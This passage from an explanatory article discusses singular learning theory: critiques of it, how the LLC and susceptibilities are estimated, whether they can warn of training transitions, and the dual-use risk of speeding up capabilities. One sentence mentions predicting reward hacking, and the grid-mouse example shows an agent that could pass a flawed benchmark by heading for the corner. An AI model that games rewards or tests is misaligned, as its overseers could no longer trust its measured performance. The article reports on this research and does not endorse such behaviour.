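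His best guess was that Resolution would only make good use of existing capabilities, and would avoid automation research that might improve general-purpose capabilities. Much of what Resolution has described fits this guess. It expects to write prompts and instructions for existing coding agents, have models from different companies check each other's work, and develop workflows that combine human and AI strengths.

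Resolution thinks current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. It plans to bring experts together, give them many chances to exercise this judgement, and gather data so that models can improve at it. Good judgement about experiments would be just as useful to a company that wanted AI to do its capabilities research. If Resolution collected data that could teach this judgement, releasing the data might advance capabilities more than releasing a paper on the LLC, so its dual-use review would need to cover datasets and software as well as papers.

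Gillen also differs from Murfet in how he weighs time against research. He considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research, and he thinks most safety research, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Someone with this view has more reason to object to a small acceleration than someone who thinks a few years of concentrated theory might solve the problem. Gillen wrote that his team didn't want joining Resolution to be taken as an endorsement of everything else there, and that Resolution planned to publish some of their future discussions about the risk.

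## The case that the methods will matter little to training

People who hope SLT will help alignment and people who worry it will help capabilities both assume that the theory describes how large networks learn, which sceptics doubt. Watanabe's free energy formula concerns Bayesian learning and is exact only in the limit of infinite data, whereas developers train models by gradient descent on finite datasets. Sceptics also question whether learning in a large model divides into distinct phases. Proponents have publicly conceded a good part of this criticism, and much of the remaining dispute is about what experiments on larger networks would show.

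### Finite data and approximate singularities

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used LLC estimates in his own research, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks never get enough data for SLT to describe Bayesian learning in them correctly. He accepts that some amount of data would be enough for any given network. But the theory holds the number of weights fixed while the data grows, and in a network with very many weights, the terms that the free energy formula leaves out can be huge. In the worst case, the data needed to make them negligible grows exponentially with a power of the number of weights.

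The theorems also require the degeneracy to be exact. Suppose the loss is L = w⁴ + 0.0001w². At a tolerance of 0.0001, the valley is about 0.2 wide, as it would be for w⁴ alone. But once the tolerance falls well below 10⁻⁸, the small added term dominates and the valley narrows as it would for a quadratic, so the LLC is 1/2 rather than the 1/4 of w⁴ alone. Vaintrob points out that almost any slight mismatch between a network and its data has this effect. SLT's prediction for unlimited data is then the same as that of classical statistics, apart from small corrections for symmetries built into the architecture.

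One could answer that 1/4 is the useful number, because with realistic amounts of data the valley behaves as if the small term weren't there. Vaintrob agrees that worst-case arguments are often too pessimistic, and that an idealised loss might still describe a real network well. But the idealisation works here because one term is much smaller than the other, and he doesn't think trained networks have such a clear gap in size between terms.

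Vaintrob's example is a network that learns to write a large weight matrix as the product of two others. The posterior's behaviour depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. SLT makes an interesting prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real models, most of them follow a power law with an exponent between about 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, the 100th value is 16% of the first, and the 101st is less than half a percent smaller than the 100th, so there is no natural point below which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob concludes that SLT gets the free energy wrong here even as a first approximation. He left out much of the mathematics, and he acknowledges that this kind of factorisation may be a poor model of learning in general.

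He also discusses small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Mean field theory, a rival approach from physics, predicts how these networks behave under Bayesian learning, and experiments have confirmed its predictions. In this theory, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a shared distribution, and the free energy doesn't come mainly from the region around any one degenerate solution.

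Murfet answers such objections by saying that experiments have to settle whether the approximation is good enough. In 2023 he told another critic that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data, citing the experiment with pentagons and hexagons. He called it an open question whether the formula would remain useful at the scale of large language models and their datasets.

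The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. One SLT researcher objected to describing SLT as a theory of the infinite limit, since physicists and statisticians routinely apply similar approximations to finite systems. A critic replied that people can also estimate the omitted terms by reasoning. He guessed that networks usually start to generalise correctly with less data than it takes for the formula's main terms to outweigh the rest. If so, the formula would become accurate only after the network had learned what its developer wanted. Neither cited a measurement on a large network.

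### What the theory explains about generalisation

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen. A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, could fit those images in many ways that would fail on new ones. Such networks can often fit randomly labelled images too. Yet training on the real labels usually finds a solution that works on new images.

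Skalse disputes the explanation that SLT seems to offer for generalisation, in which the posterior favours solutions with a low LLC, these correspond to simple functions, and simple functions tend to generalise. Skalse rejects the second step because the LLC depends on how the weights produce a function as well as on the function itself. For example, a model might have one weight, w, and be able to learn only functions of the form y = cx. If its designer sets c = w³, the LLC is 1/6 when the correct answer is c = 0 and 1/2 when it is c = 1. If the designer sets c = 1 + w³ instead, the two LLCs swap, even though the model can still learn exactly the same functions.

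Skalse gave the example of a polynomial with 15 weights, in which he said a more complicated curve had a lower LLC than a simpler one. Murfet wasn't sure this was true of that polynomial, but he agreed that somebody could build a model where it was. SLT's theorems would apply to such a model just as they apply to neural networks, so they can't explain by themselves why neural networks generalise better. Skalse adds that classical learning theory already explains why any well-behaved model generalises when it has enough data, but the puzzle is why neural networks do so with relatively little.

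Skalse prefers a different explanation. In a neural network, simple functions correspond to exponentially more settings of the weights than complicated ones do. Training behaves roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data, so it usually finds a simple function. He thinks this fact about networks makes SLT's machinery unnecessary.

Murfet replied that he thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with so many weights can generalise at all, but that its results were far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Skalse said he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to SLT had left readers thinking it explained more than it did. He saw its value in the study of phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

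Another proponent objected that the polynomial is a misleading comparison, because its weights have the same freedom to vary whichever function it learns. A ReLU network, by contrast, can represent a curve as a series of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the curve. Simpler curves have more of these movable joints, so in such a network a low LLC goes with simplicity. Skalse thought this correlation almost certainly held for neural networks, but he criticised SLT's general theorems for leaving out the facts about networks that produce it.

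An engineer would also want those missing facts. Murfet's main worry about spillover was that people might work backwards from a theory of learning to better architectures. A theory that applies equally to well-designed and badly designed models gives them little help with this. They could still measure the LLC of each design after training it, but by then they could simply test it on new data.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

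Wang and Murfet call the link between the posterior and SGD a hypothesis, and the main evidence they cite is experimental. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) compared how often SGD finds a given function with the probability that Bayesian learning assigns to it. The two correlated strongly, with smaller differences that depended on hyperparameters.

Skalse doesn't share the common objection that SLT studies the wrong learning process, because he considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling. Murfet, who has more reason to defend the theory, said he probably saw the gap between the two as bigger than Skalse did. One commenter on Skalse's post argued that the difference must matter, since networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers when a general solution is available. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some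 probability under the posterior, so it should appear occasionally. To decide between them, someone would have to compare how often networks memorise with the probability of memorising under the posterior.

Even if the correlation is strong, developers care about the differences that remain. They spend much of their effort choosing learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, and they can't work out what these choices do from a theory of the posterior alone.

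In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to bring SGD into the theory by modelling it late in training as diffusion through a porous material. For plain SGD with reasonable hyperparameters, they derive a long-run distribution of weights that is close to a tempered (rescaled) version of the posterior, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. The result holds only if training settles into a steady distribution, but developers of large models generally stop while the loss is still falling. They also generally use other optimisers, such as Adam.

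*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), written by an outsider who warns that he had read little of the literature, raises the same objection about unfinished training and then suggests an answer. SGD's steps are noisy, and more so with higher learning rates and smaller batches. SGD can't act on differences in loss that are smaller than this noise, so a region of weights with only such differences behaves as if it were degenerate, even if no two settings in it compute the same function. Arguments like those of SLT might therefore apply once training reaches this noise floor, even if the network never gets close to a minimum.

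Nobody has worked this suggestion out for large networks. If it worked, the theory would include the learning rate and batch size, which trainers have to choose anyway, and this would improve the prospects for spillover. In the 2026 exchange, the SLT researcher said he expected the posterior to turn out to govern much of what SGD does, but that showing this "remains in the future".

### Do phase transitions organise training?

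Developmental interpretability began with the idea that networks acquire much of their structure in phase transitions. When Timaeus launched in 2023, it said the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody had established how common these transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

A reader of the launch post asked whether anyone had shown that true phase transitions occur outside toy models. Many loss curves are S-shaped, falling slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but this can happen just because several parts of a network depend on one another. Suppose the output is the product of two weights that both start at 0.01, and the correct output is 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither grows much while both are small. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the output takes 2.3 units of time to rise from 0.0001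 to 0.01, and another 3.4 to reach 0.9. The reader suspected that induction heads produce S-shaped curves for a reason like this, without any shift in the minimum of a quantity such as the free energy.

Murfet agreed that the link between the two kinds of transition isn't obvious, but he said researchers can ask whether a transition of the posterior underlies a given change in training. With enough data, the only real condition is that the later solution must have a higher LLC than the earlier one, which researchers can check by estimating both. He granted that nobody had established such transitions outside toy networks, but thought people could be reasonably confident that they exist. He and the reader agreed that toy cases like the product of weights count as transitions in training, but the reader still wished that researchers would say whether by "transition" they meant an S-shaped curve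 or something more precise.

Transitions are easy to find under this broad definition, but researchers may not be able to see the ones that matter. Murfet expected transitions to come in a range of sizes. The largest, such as the onset of in-context learning, change how the whole network computes, and researchers would find these first. Smaller ones would require better instruments and more compute. He thought the programme could fail if a few large transitions, which people could notice without any new theory, were followed by a "desert" and all the transitions that matter for alignment lay beyond it. Those transitions would be too small to find without a great deal of compute or much more sophisticated ideas.

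In a later discussion, Murfet called concerns about the focus on phase transitions "well-taken". He responded by proposing the restricted LLC, which applies the measurement to one part of a network or one kind of data and so might reveal changes that a single number for the whole model would hide. He also reported stages in small transformers in which the LLC fell while the loss stayed roughly constant. If such stages are common, the LLC can reveal more than the few large changes visible in the loss. But these models were small, and a change that is invisible in the loss need not be important.

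### What follows if the sceptics are right

If these objections hold, AI companies will find little in SLT that improves their training, and the risk of spillover is small. SLT would also be less useful for safety. Murfet argued for the research on the grounds that alignment may need a deep theory of learning, but SLT could not supply one if it failed to describe large networks. The money and time spent on it would then mostly be wasted.

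The two uses might not fail to the same degree. A developer who wants lower loss can try a method and see whether the loss falls, with little need to know why. A safety team may want to know how a model will behave in situations that it can't reproduce in testing, so it has to rely more on the theory being right. SLT could therefore produce methods that improve training but that nobody understands well enough to trust for safety. This would be the worst outcome for its proponents, who accept some risk of spillover because they expect a larger benefit to alignment.

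### Tools without a correct theory

Scaling laws and muP show that developers will use a method without a correct theory behind it. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls muP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, and says some would call it the only one. A few days earlier, the same author observed in *Quick Paper Review* that the people building AI systems were mostly pessimistic about such theory. They adopted muP because it worked, and most other theories of deep learning have produced no methods for them to try.

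SLT's methods could succeed even if Vaintrob's objection is right. He admires much of Timaeus's experimental work and argues that it doesn't depend on SLT's central approximation. To estimate a susceptibility, for example, researchers sample weights near those of the trained model. They record how the loss changes when one component of the network varies, and whether that change rises and falls with the loss on a particular token. This calculation doesn't use the free energy formula or need an exact singularity. The estimated LLC may also be useful even if it doesn't behave as it should under the theorems. Vaintrob believes it often doesn't, but he and Nina Panickssery found that it distinguished networks that had learned modular addition from those that had memorised the answers.

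The two main patterning experiments differ in how much theory they need. To speed up or delay a circuit, Wang and Murfet needed only the relation between small changes in the data and small changes in the model. To choose between two rules for matching brackets, they also relied on the SLT result that the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC when two solutions have equal loss. The circuit method could still work if that result fails in large networks. Both methods would fail if SGD stopped following the posterior closely enough.

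With a correct theory, developers could also predict where a method stops working. Without one, they have to test the method again whenever the model, data or optimiser changes much. Testing muP takes fairly little compute, because they can train a few small models of different widths and check that the best learning rate stays the same. To test patterning, they would have to calculate new data weights, train with them, and compare the resulting structure with the prediction and with the structure from an ordinary run. Even if patterning worked on small models, they would need to repeat the test on larger ones before relying on it for an expensive run.

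## Whether training transitions can be detected in time to act

A trainer could use the LLC as an alarm without believing the theory behind it, as long as the LLC changed before the model's behaviour did. In small networks, the LLC often changes when the network learns something new. But researchers have mostly found these matches afterwards, by analysing saved checkpoints, while an alarm has to work during the run, before anyone knows what the model will learn next.

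### How researchers estimate the LLC

Nobody can directly measure the volume of low-loss settings around a checkpoint with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and see how much the loss rises:

1. Take a checkpoint and record its loss.
2. Run SGLD from the checkpoint's weights. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise.
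3. Average the loss over the steps, usually from several independent runs of the sampler (chains).
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from this average and multiply the difference by nβ.

Here n is the number of data points, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how much the loss counts relative to the noise. A larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the bottom of the valley, as more data would. If nβ is 100, the checkpoint's loss is 3.00, and the samples' average loss is 3.12, then the estimate is 100 × (3.12 − 3.00) = 12.

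Multiplying by nβ makes the result agree with the definition of the LLC. In a bowl-shaped valley, the noise raises the loss by an average of 1/(2nβ) for each weight, however steep the bowl is. Multiplying by nβ leaves 1/2 per weight, so a bowl with 24 weights would give an estimate of 12. For a loss of w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/4, the correct LLC.

Researchers choose β in different ways. Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on 5 million sequences, for which this rule gives an nβ of about 324,000. A value that large requires very small sampler steps and long chains. They used the batch size of 100 in place of n, which lowers nβ to about 22. The samples then reach higher losses, so the estimate describes the valley at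 a coarser tolerance. For the earlier example of w⁴ + 0.0001w², the estimate would be about 1/4 rather than the exact 1/2.

The localisation strength, γ, sets how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. If the pull is too weak, a chain can drift into a region with lower loss. In the example above, an average sampled loss of 2.98 would give an estimate of −2, an impossible value for the LLC, which is always positive. If the pull is too strong, the samples barely explore the valley. Drift is a particular risk partway through training, when the checkpoint isn't at a minimum and the loss still falls in some directions. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, but they regard the reason this works as an open problem.

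An estimate can also fail because the step size is too large, which makes the numbers diverge, or too small, which means the chains end before they have explored enough. Hoogland and colleagues found suitable settings by trying many combinations on final checkpoints, then checked them on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. A live run has no final checkpoint, so a trainer would have to reuse settings from a previous run and hope they still work.

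The LLC can be calculated exactly for a few models, so the estimator can be checked against them. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested it on linear networks that compress 100 inputs through a narrower layer. The estimates followed the theoretical curve as the layer widened, but the coefficients of the fitted curve were about 13% too low. For polynomials, the estimates fell below the expected 1/2 per coefficient. The likelier explanation is that high powers of a number smaller than one hardly affect the loss, so the sampler can vary their coefficients almost freely. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients give the same function when the inputs are limited to an interval, but two different polynomials never agree across a whole interval. Results like these are a reason to trust changes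 in the LLC under fixed settings more than its absolute value.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3.4 million weights for 50,000 steps. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

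| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use the position of each token |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look back at the previous token, the first part of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved later in a passage |
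| 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The boundaries between these stages do not stand out in the loss curve. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, each started from different random weights, but the last stage split further in three of them. This is good evidence that the LLC tracks real changes in a small model. It doesn't show that every important change affects the LLC, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce separate stages.

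They also trained a transformer with about 52,000 weights on a regression task. Each prompt contained examples that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to work out the rule and predict the next answer. Over the first 1,000 steps, it learned to guess zero, the best answer for a model that ignores the examples. By step 40,000, it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many of its weights shrank towards zero and the LLC fell.

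A trainer would want to know about this loss of robustness. The boundary at step 40,000, like the one at step 1,000, was clearly visible in both the loss curve and the LLC, but neither measure showed what kind of change had begun. Hoogland and colleagues learned that by testing the model on large inputs. The LLC did better than standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature, which detected only one of the four boundaries.

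An ability can also disappear while the loss improves. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on artificial data in which a model learned to use the examples in its prompt but later relied on associations stored in its weights, while its training loss kept falling. Measuring the LLC might help reveal such a switch. According to a later paper from Timaeus, Carroll and colleagues (2025) reported that the LLC rose during transitions in transformers trained on in-context regression.

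George Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the LLC to parts of a network, the approach Murfet favours, by varying the weights of one attention head at a time in a two-layer transformer. Barez and colleagues report that the heads' LLC curves diverged during training, and that heads that did similar work had similar curves. Heads with a high LLC tended to memorise common groups of tokens, while those with a low LLC tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets. The researchers also found a circuit that nobody had described before. They didn't have to decide in advance which kinds of head to look for, which would be useful in a system that warns of transitions. But the estimates take a lot of computation, and the published results come only from toy models.

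### Stages in a reinforcement learning agent

In the Timaeus paper *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. Their theory predicts that an agent progresses from simple strategies that earn little reward to complex ones that earn more. They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest.

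The agent usually went through three strategies. It began by moving up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed directly for the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average LLC estimate was 28 for random movement, 126 for heading to the corner and 329 for going to the cheese. The LLC rose quickly at each change of strategy, as the agent's reward got closer to the best possible.

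An agent that heads for the corner would get a perfect score on a test where the cheese is always there, so a poorly designed benchmark could fail to distinguish it from an agent that seeks the cheese. The LLC could help, although the estimates varied a good deal between checkpoints with the same strategy (the standard deviations were 47 and 85 for these two strategies). Elliott and colleagues found that the LLC rose alongside each transition, but they didn't find an earlier rise that would have given a trainer time to respond. Some agents also skipped the corner strategy and went straight from random movement to seeking the cheese when the reward lost less of its value with each step the mouse took.

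### Grokking

The closest thing to an advance warning comes from work on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves on them. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points. On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on the training data stayed almost constant, and the peak came before the jump in accuracy on new examples. The researchers estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so the signal didn't require testing the network on new examples.

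But Cullen and colleagues plotted these curves after training and didn't use them to forecast anything. A trainer can't recognise a peak until the curve has turned down, and an average over 100 runs may be much smoother than any one of them. A standard measure of curvature also peaked before the jump, so the LLC had no clear advantage as a warning. The two measures diverged only after the network had generalised, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature began to rise.

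The theory doesn't yet provide a threshold for the alarm. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for the LLC of this type of network at different points in training. For the network they plotted, which has 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for a typical solution late in training. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that the LLC rises, but they observed it fall. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the first layer of weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network may have a lower LLC than the late-training formula predicts.

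An alarm must also stay silent when no transition is coming. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same arithmetic task, and only 168 grokked. An alarm that went off in every run would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. He estimated LLCs only for the runs that grokked, so his results can't show whether the LLC would have distinguished them from the rest.

Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy could explain how long grokking takes. He proposed, by analogy with chemical reactions, that the delay between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. The 168 runs showed a trend in the expected direction, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in the delay. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between the starting and final states, and two reactions with the same overall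 energy change can have very different barriers. Lakkapragada leaves estimating this barrier to future work. His calculation also uses the free energy after grokking, which nobody can measure until grokking has happened.

A second experiment used 60 copies of the network that compresses inputs into polygons. The direction of the trend depended on the method used to identify transitions in the loss curve, and he called the result inconclusive.

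### Finding a transition and predicting one

In these studies, no researchers used an LLC reading to correctly forecast a transition before they knew the outcome, or to change a decision in a live run. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the evidence as largely retrospective, and they make the same criticism of nearly all research that claims a model's internals change before its behaviour. Researchers usually study a finished mechanism, devise a measure of it, and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. A trainer who doesn't know what the model is about to learn can't devise the measure in time.

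The LLC avoids part of this problem because researchers can estimate it without knowing the mechanism. But Hoogland and colleagues' method of finding stages still relies on hindsight, because they fitted a smooth curve to estimates from the whole run. The stage boundaries depend on how much they smoothed the curve, how far apart the checkpoints were, and how flat the curve had to be to count as level. During a run, a trainer would have only the estimates so far, and an apparent plateau might turn out to be noise.

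Hoogland and colleagues' experiments contain possible early signs of transitions. In both the two-layer language model and a one-layer version, the LLC fell before a noticeable bump in the loss. In the two-layer model, the heads that later made up the induction circuit also began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed. The researchers saw this by measuring the connections between pairs of heads, and they knew which pairs mattered because they had already identified the finished circuit.

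A proper test of the LLC as an alarm would be fairly simple. Researchers would use one set of runs to choose the sampler's settings and a rule for raising the alarm. They would then apply both to new runs in progress, including some with no transition, and count the false alarms and missed transitions. They would also record how far ahead each warning came and compare the results with those of an alarm based on the loss. This is practical with small networks, since Lakkapragada's 500 arithmetic runs took just over a week on ordinary processors.

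Other methods have come closer to forecasting. Barez and colleagues describe one that fine-tunes small models on a task to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another method uses signs such as falling variety in a model's outputs to predict reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people want. Its predictions scored 0.82 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

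### What a trainer could do with a warning

A trainer who received a reliable warning could change the mixture of training data, filter some out, adjust the training settings, or stop the run to save compute. If the warning came slightly late, the trainer could return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data.

The least risky response to an uncertain warning may be to branch the run, continuing from the same checkpoint with two versions of the data and comparing the results. If each branch lasts 5% of the planned steps, the experiment adds 5% to the training compute, because one branch can carry on as the main run. The comparison would also help to interpret the warning, since a rise in the LLC might come from a desirable skill or an undesirable one.

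A warning about a transition is useful only if it comes while the outcome can still change. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that restarted training from the same checkpoint with different random noise. Runs that restarted early could end up in separate low-loss regions, while runs that restarted later usually reached solutions with no loss barrier between them. In other work, poor data early in training caused permanent deficits, but the same data later did not. If a trainer waits for clear confirmation of a transition, changing the data might therefore no longer have much effect.

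Estimating the LLC takes time too. In the two-layer language model, the LLC started to fall at about step 6,500, and the induction heads began to form at about step 8,500. One estimate used 20 chains of 200 steps, and each of these 4,000 steps took roughly as much computation as a training step. If one processor had started an estimate at step 6,500 while another of the same speed continued training, the estimate would have finished at about step 10,500. Running the chains on 20 processors at once would have cut the delay to about 200 training steps, but a trainer would still need several estimates to be sure that the LLC was falling.

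### What the readings cost

Training the two-layer language model took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, while estimating the LLC across its checkpoints took about 200. Hoogland and colleagues later used fewer chains and a different type of processor. For each of these runs, training took about 1.5 hours and estimation about 2, so estimation still more than doubled the computation.

Tracking the training loss takes almost no extra compute, since training already calculates it at every step. Hoogland and colleagues measured the loss on new text with 512 sequences. A full LLC estimate processed 400,000 sequences and also calculated gradients for them, which typically triples the compute per sequence. By this count, the estimate took more than 2,000 times as much compute as measuring the loss on new text.

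Benchmark checks also avoid calculating gradients, and they can reveal changes that the overall loss obscures. For example, researchers can detect induction heads by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. Hong and Hong (2025) used even simpler measures in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write text one character at a time, then counted the real and invented words in its output and measured their average length. This revealed a transition that wasn't apparent in the loss. They tested only one small model, but the measurement needed little more than a sample of its output.

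A trainer who knows which ability to watch for can therefore usually do so with less computation than the LLC requires. The LLC is more useful when nobody knows what to test, if the trainer has enough computing power to take readings often. Each estimate should take a smaller share of the computation in longer runs if the sampler doesn't need more steps. In a run of a million steps with the same batch size, an estimate that took 4,000 steps would add 0.4% to the computation. But the stage in which the LLC fell lasted for only 4% of the language model's training. To get two readings within a stage of that length, a trainer would need about 50 evenly spaced readings over the whole run, which would add 20% to the computation.

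## Whether the measurements can steer what a model learns

A trainer who sees the LLC change during a run can't tell from it which data to add or remove. Susceptibilities are more useful for this because they connect individual pieces of training data to individual parts of a model. Wang and Murfet ran two experiments to test whether these connections are enough to steer training. In one of them, making the induction circuit form sooner did not lower the model's loss on ordinary text, a result that bears directly on spillover.

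### How an average responds to a change in the data

Suppose a trainer replaces a small fraction h of the usual training data with other data, such as a single token in its context. The loss at each setting of the weights w changes from L(w) to L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the usual data. The posterior shifts towards settings that predict the new data well, and the average of any observable φ shifts with it. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the susceptibility χ as the rate at which this average changes with h at h = 0, divided by nβ, which sets how strongly the posterior responds to loss.

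Researchers could estimate this rate by sampling from the posterior before and after the change, but they only need the samples from before. A setting's posterior probability depends on its loss through the factor e^(−nβ × loss), so changing the data multiplies that probability by e^(−nβhΔL). The new average is therefore a weighted average over the old samples:

⟨φ⟩_h = mean(φ e^(−nβhΔL)) / mean(e^(−nβhΔL))

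At h = 0 every exponential equals 1. The numerator's slope there is −nβ mean(φΔL), and the denominator's is −nβ mean(ΔL). The quotient rule then gives the slope of the whole expression:

−nβ [mean(φΔL) − mean(φ) mean(ΔL)]

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Dividing by nβ leaves:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, explain the result by picturing the samples as a cloud of points. Changing the data shifts probability from samples with an above-average ΔL to the others. The average of φ therefore falls if φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, and stays the same if the two are uncorrelated.

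Four samples are enough to show the calculation. Let nβ be 100, the value that Wang and Murfet used in one of their experiments.

| Sample | φ | ΔL | Relative weight at h = 0.1 | Relative weight at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.03 | 1.35 | 20.09 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.01 | 1.11 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The average of φ is 2.5 and the covariance is 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025 and the slope is −2.5. For h = 0.1, the slope predicts an average of 2.25, close to the exact weighted average of 2.253. For h = 1, where the new data replaces the old completely, the slope predicts 0, but the exact average is 1.16, and no reweighting of these samples could bring the average below 1. A susceptibility therefore predicts the effect of small changes in the data well but can be badly wrong about large ones.

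Researchers draw the samples with SGLD, as they do for the LLC. At each sample, they record the observable and the loss on every token they want to test. They can therefore test many tokens with one set of samples, without retraining the model. Elliott and Murfet proved in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026) that these kinds of estimates converge to the true susceptibility as the amount of data grows. The proof gives less assurance about an actual experiment, because SGLD samples only approximately follow the posterior and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has good theoretical control over the error.

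### Using susceptibilities to find structure

Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that what a susceptibility describes depends on the choice of observable. If the observable is the loss on another example, the susceptibility is a Bayesian version of an influence function. To study a model's internal structure, Baker and colleagues instead measured how much the overall loss rose when they varied one attention head at a time. The average rise is closely related to the head's LLC, so the susceptibility roughly measures how much more or less tightly the data would constrain that head if a token were given more weight.

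Once researchers have subtracted each head's average, the sign of the susceptibility is informative too. It is negative when the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a certain token less likely, in which case the head is probably helping to predict that token. A positive value suggests that the head works against the token, perhaps by favouring another continuation.

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had followed through its stages of training. They measured 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets against each of the model's 16 heads, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head in a layer and mostly distinguished the starts of words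 from their ends.

The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated all five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit from the other eleven. It did so in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. They already knew which heads to expect, so this was a test of the method rather than a discovery. The third component seemed to involve bracket matching, though less clearly.

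Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for structure that was not known in advance. They measured 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights, and grouped those with similar susceptibilities. This produced 510 clusters, including ones for opening brackets in mathematical functions, words that start a sentence, and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features found with sparse autoencoders, a different technique, in a related model with 70 million weights. The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

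Gordon and colleagues attribute the clusters to patterns in the data. A token may follow its context for several reasons at once, such as grammar and the conventions of computer code. Its susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, so tokens that appear for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. One pattern can also appear in many examples that look different, so a trainer who tried to remove it by deleting obvious cases could miss most of the examples that contain it. Wang and Murfet consider this a reason to select data by susceptibility instead.

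### Running the calculation in reverse

For patterning, the researcher arranges the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row for each observable and one column for each training sample. Let dh be a list of small changes to the samples' weights and dμ the resulting changes in the observables' averages. Leaving out the constant nβ, they are related by:

dμ = χ dh

Someone who wants to interpret a model starts with dh and finds dμ. Patterning starts with a desired dμ and solves for dh:

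dh = χ⁺ dμ

χ⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which is used in place of the ordinary inverse when a matrix has more columns than rows. There are usually far more samples than observables, so many reweightings would have the desired effect. The pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If no reweighting can reach the target, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

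Take two observables and three samples, with these susceptibilities:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observable 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Observable 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

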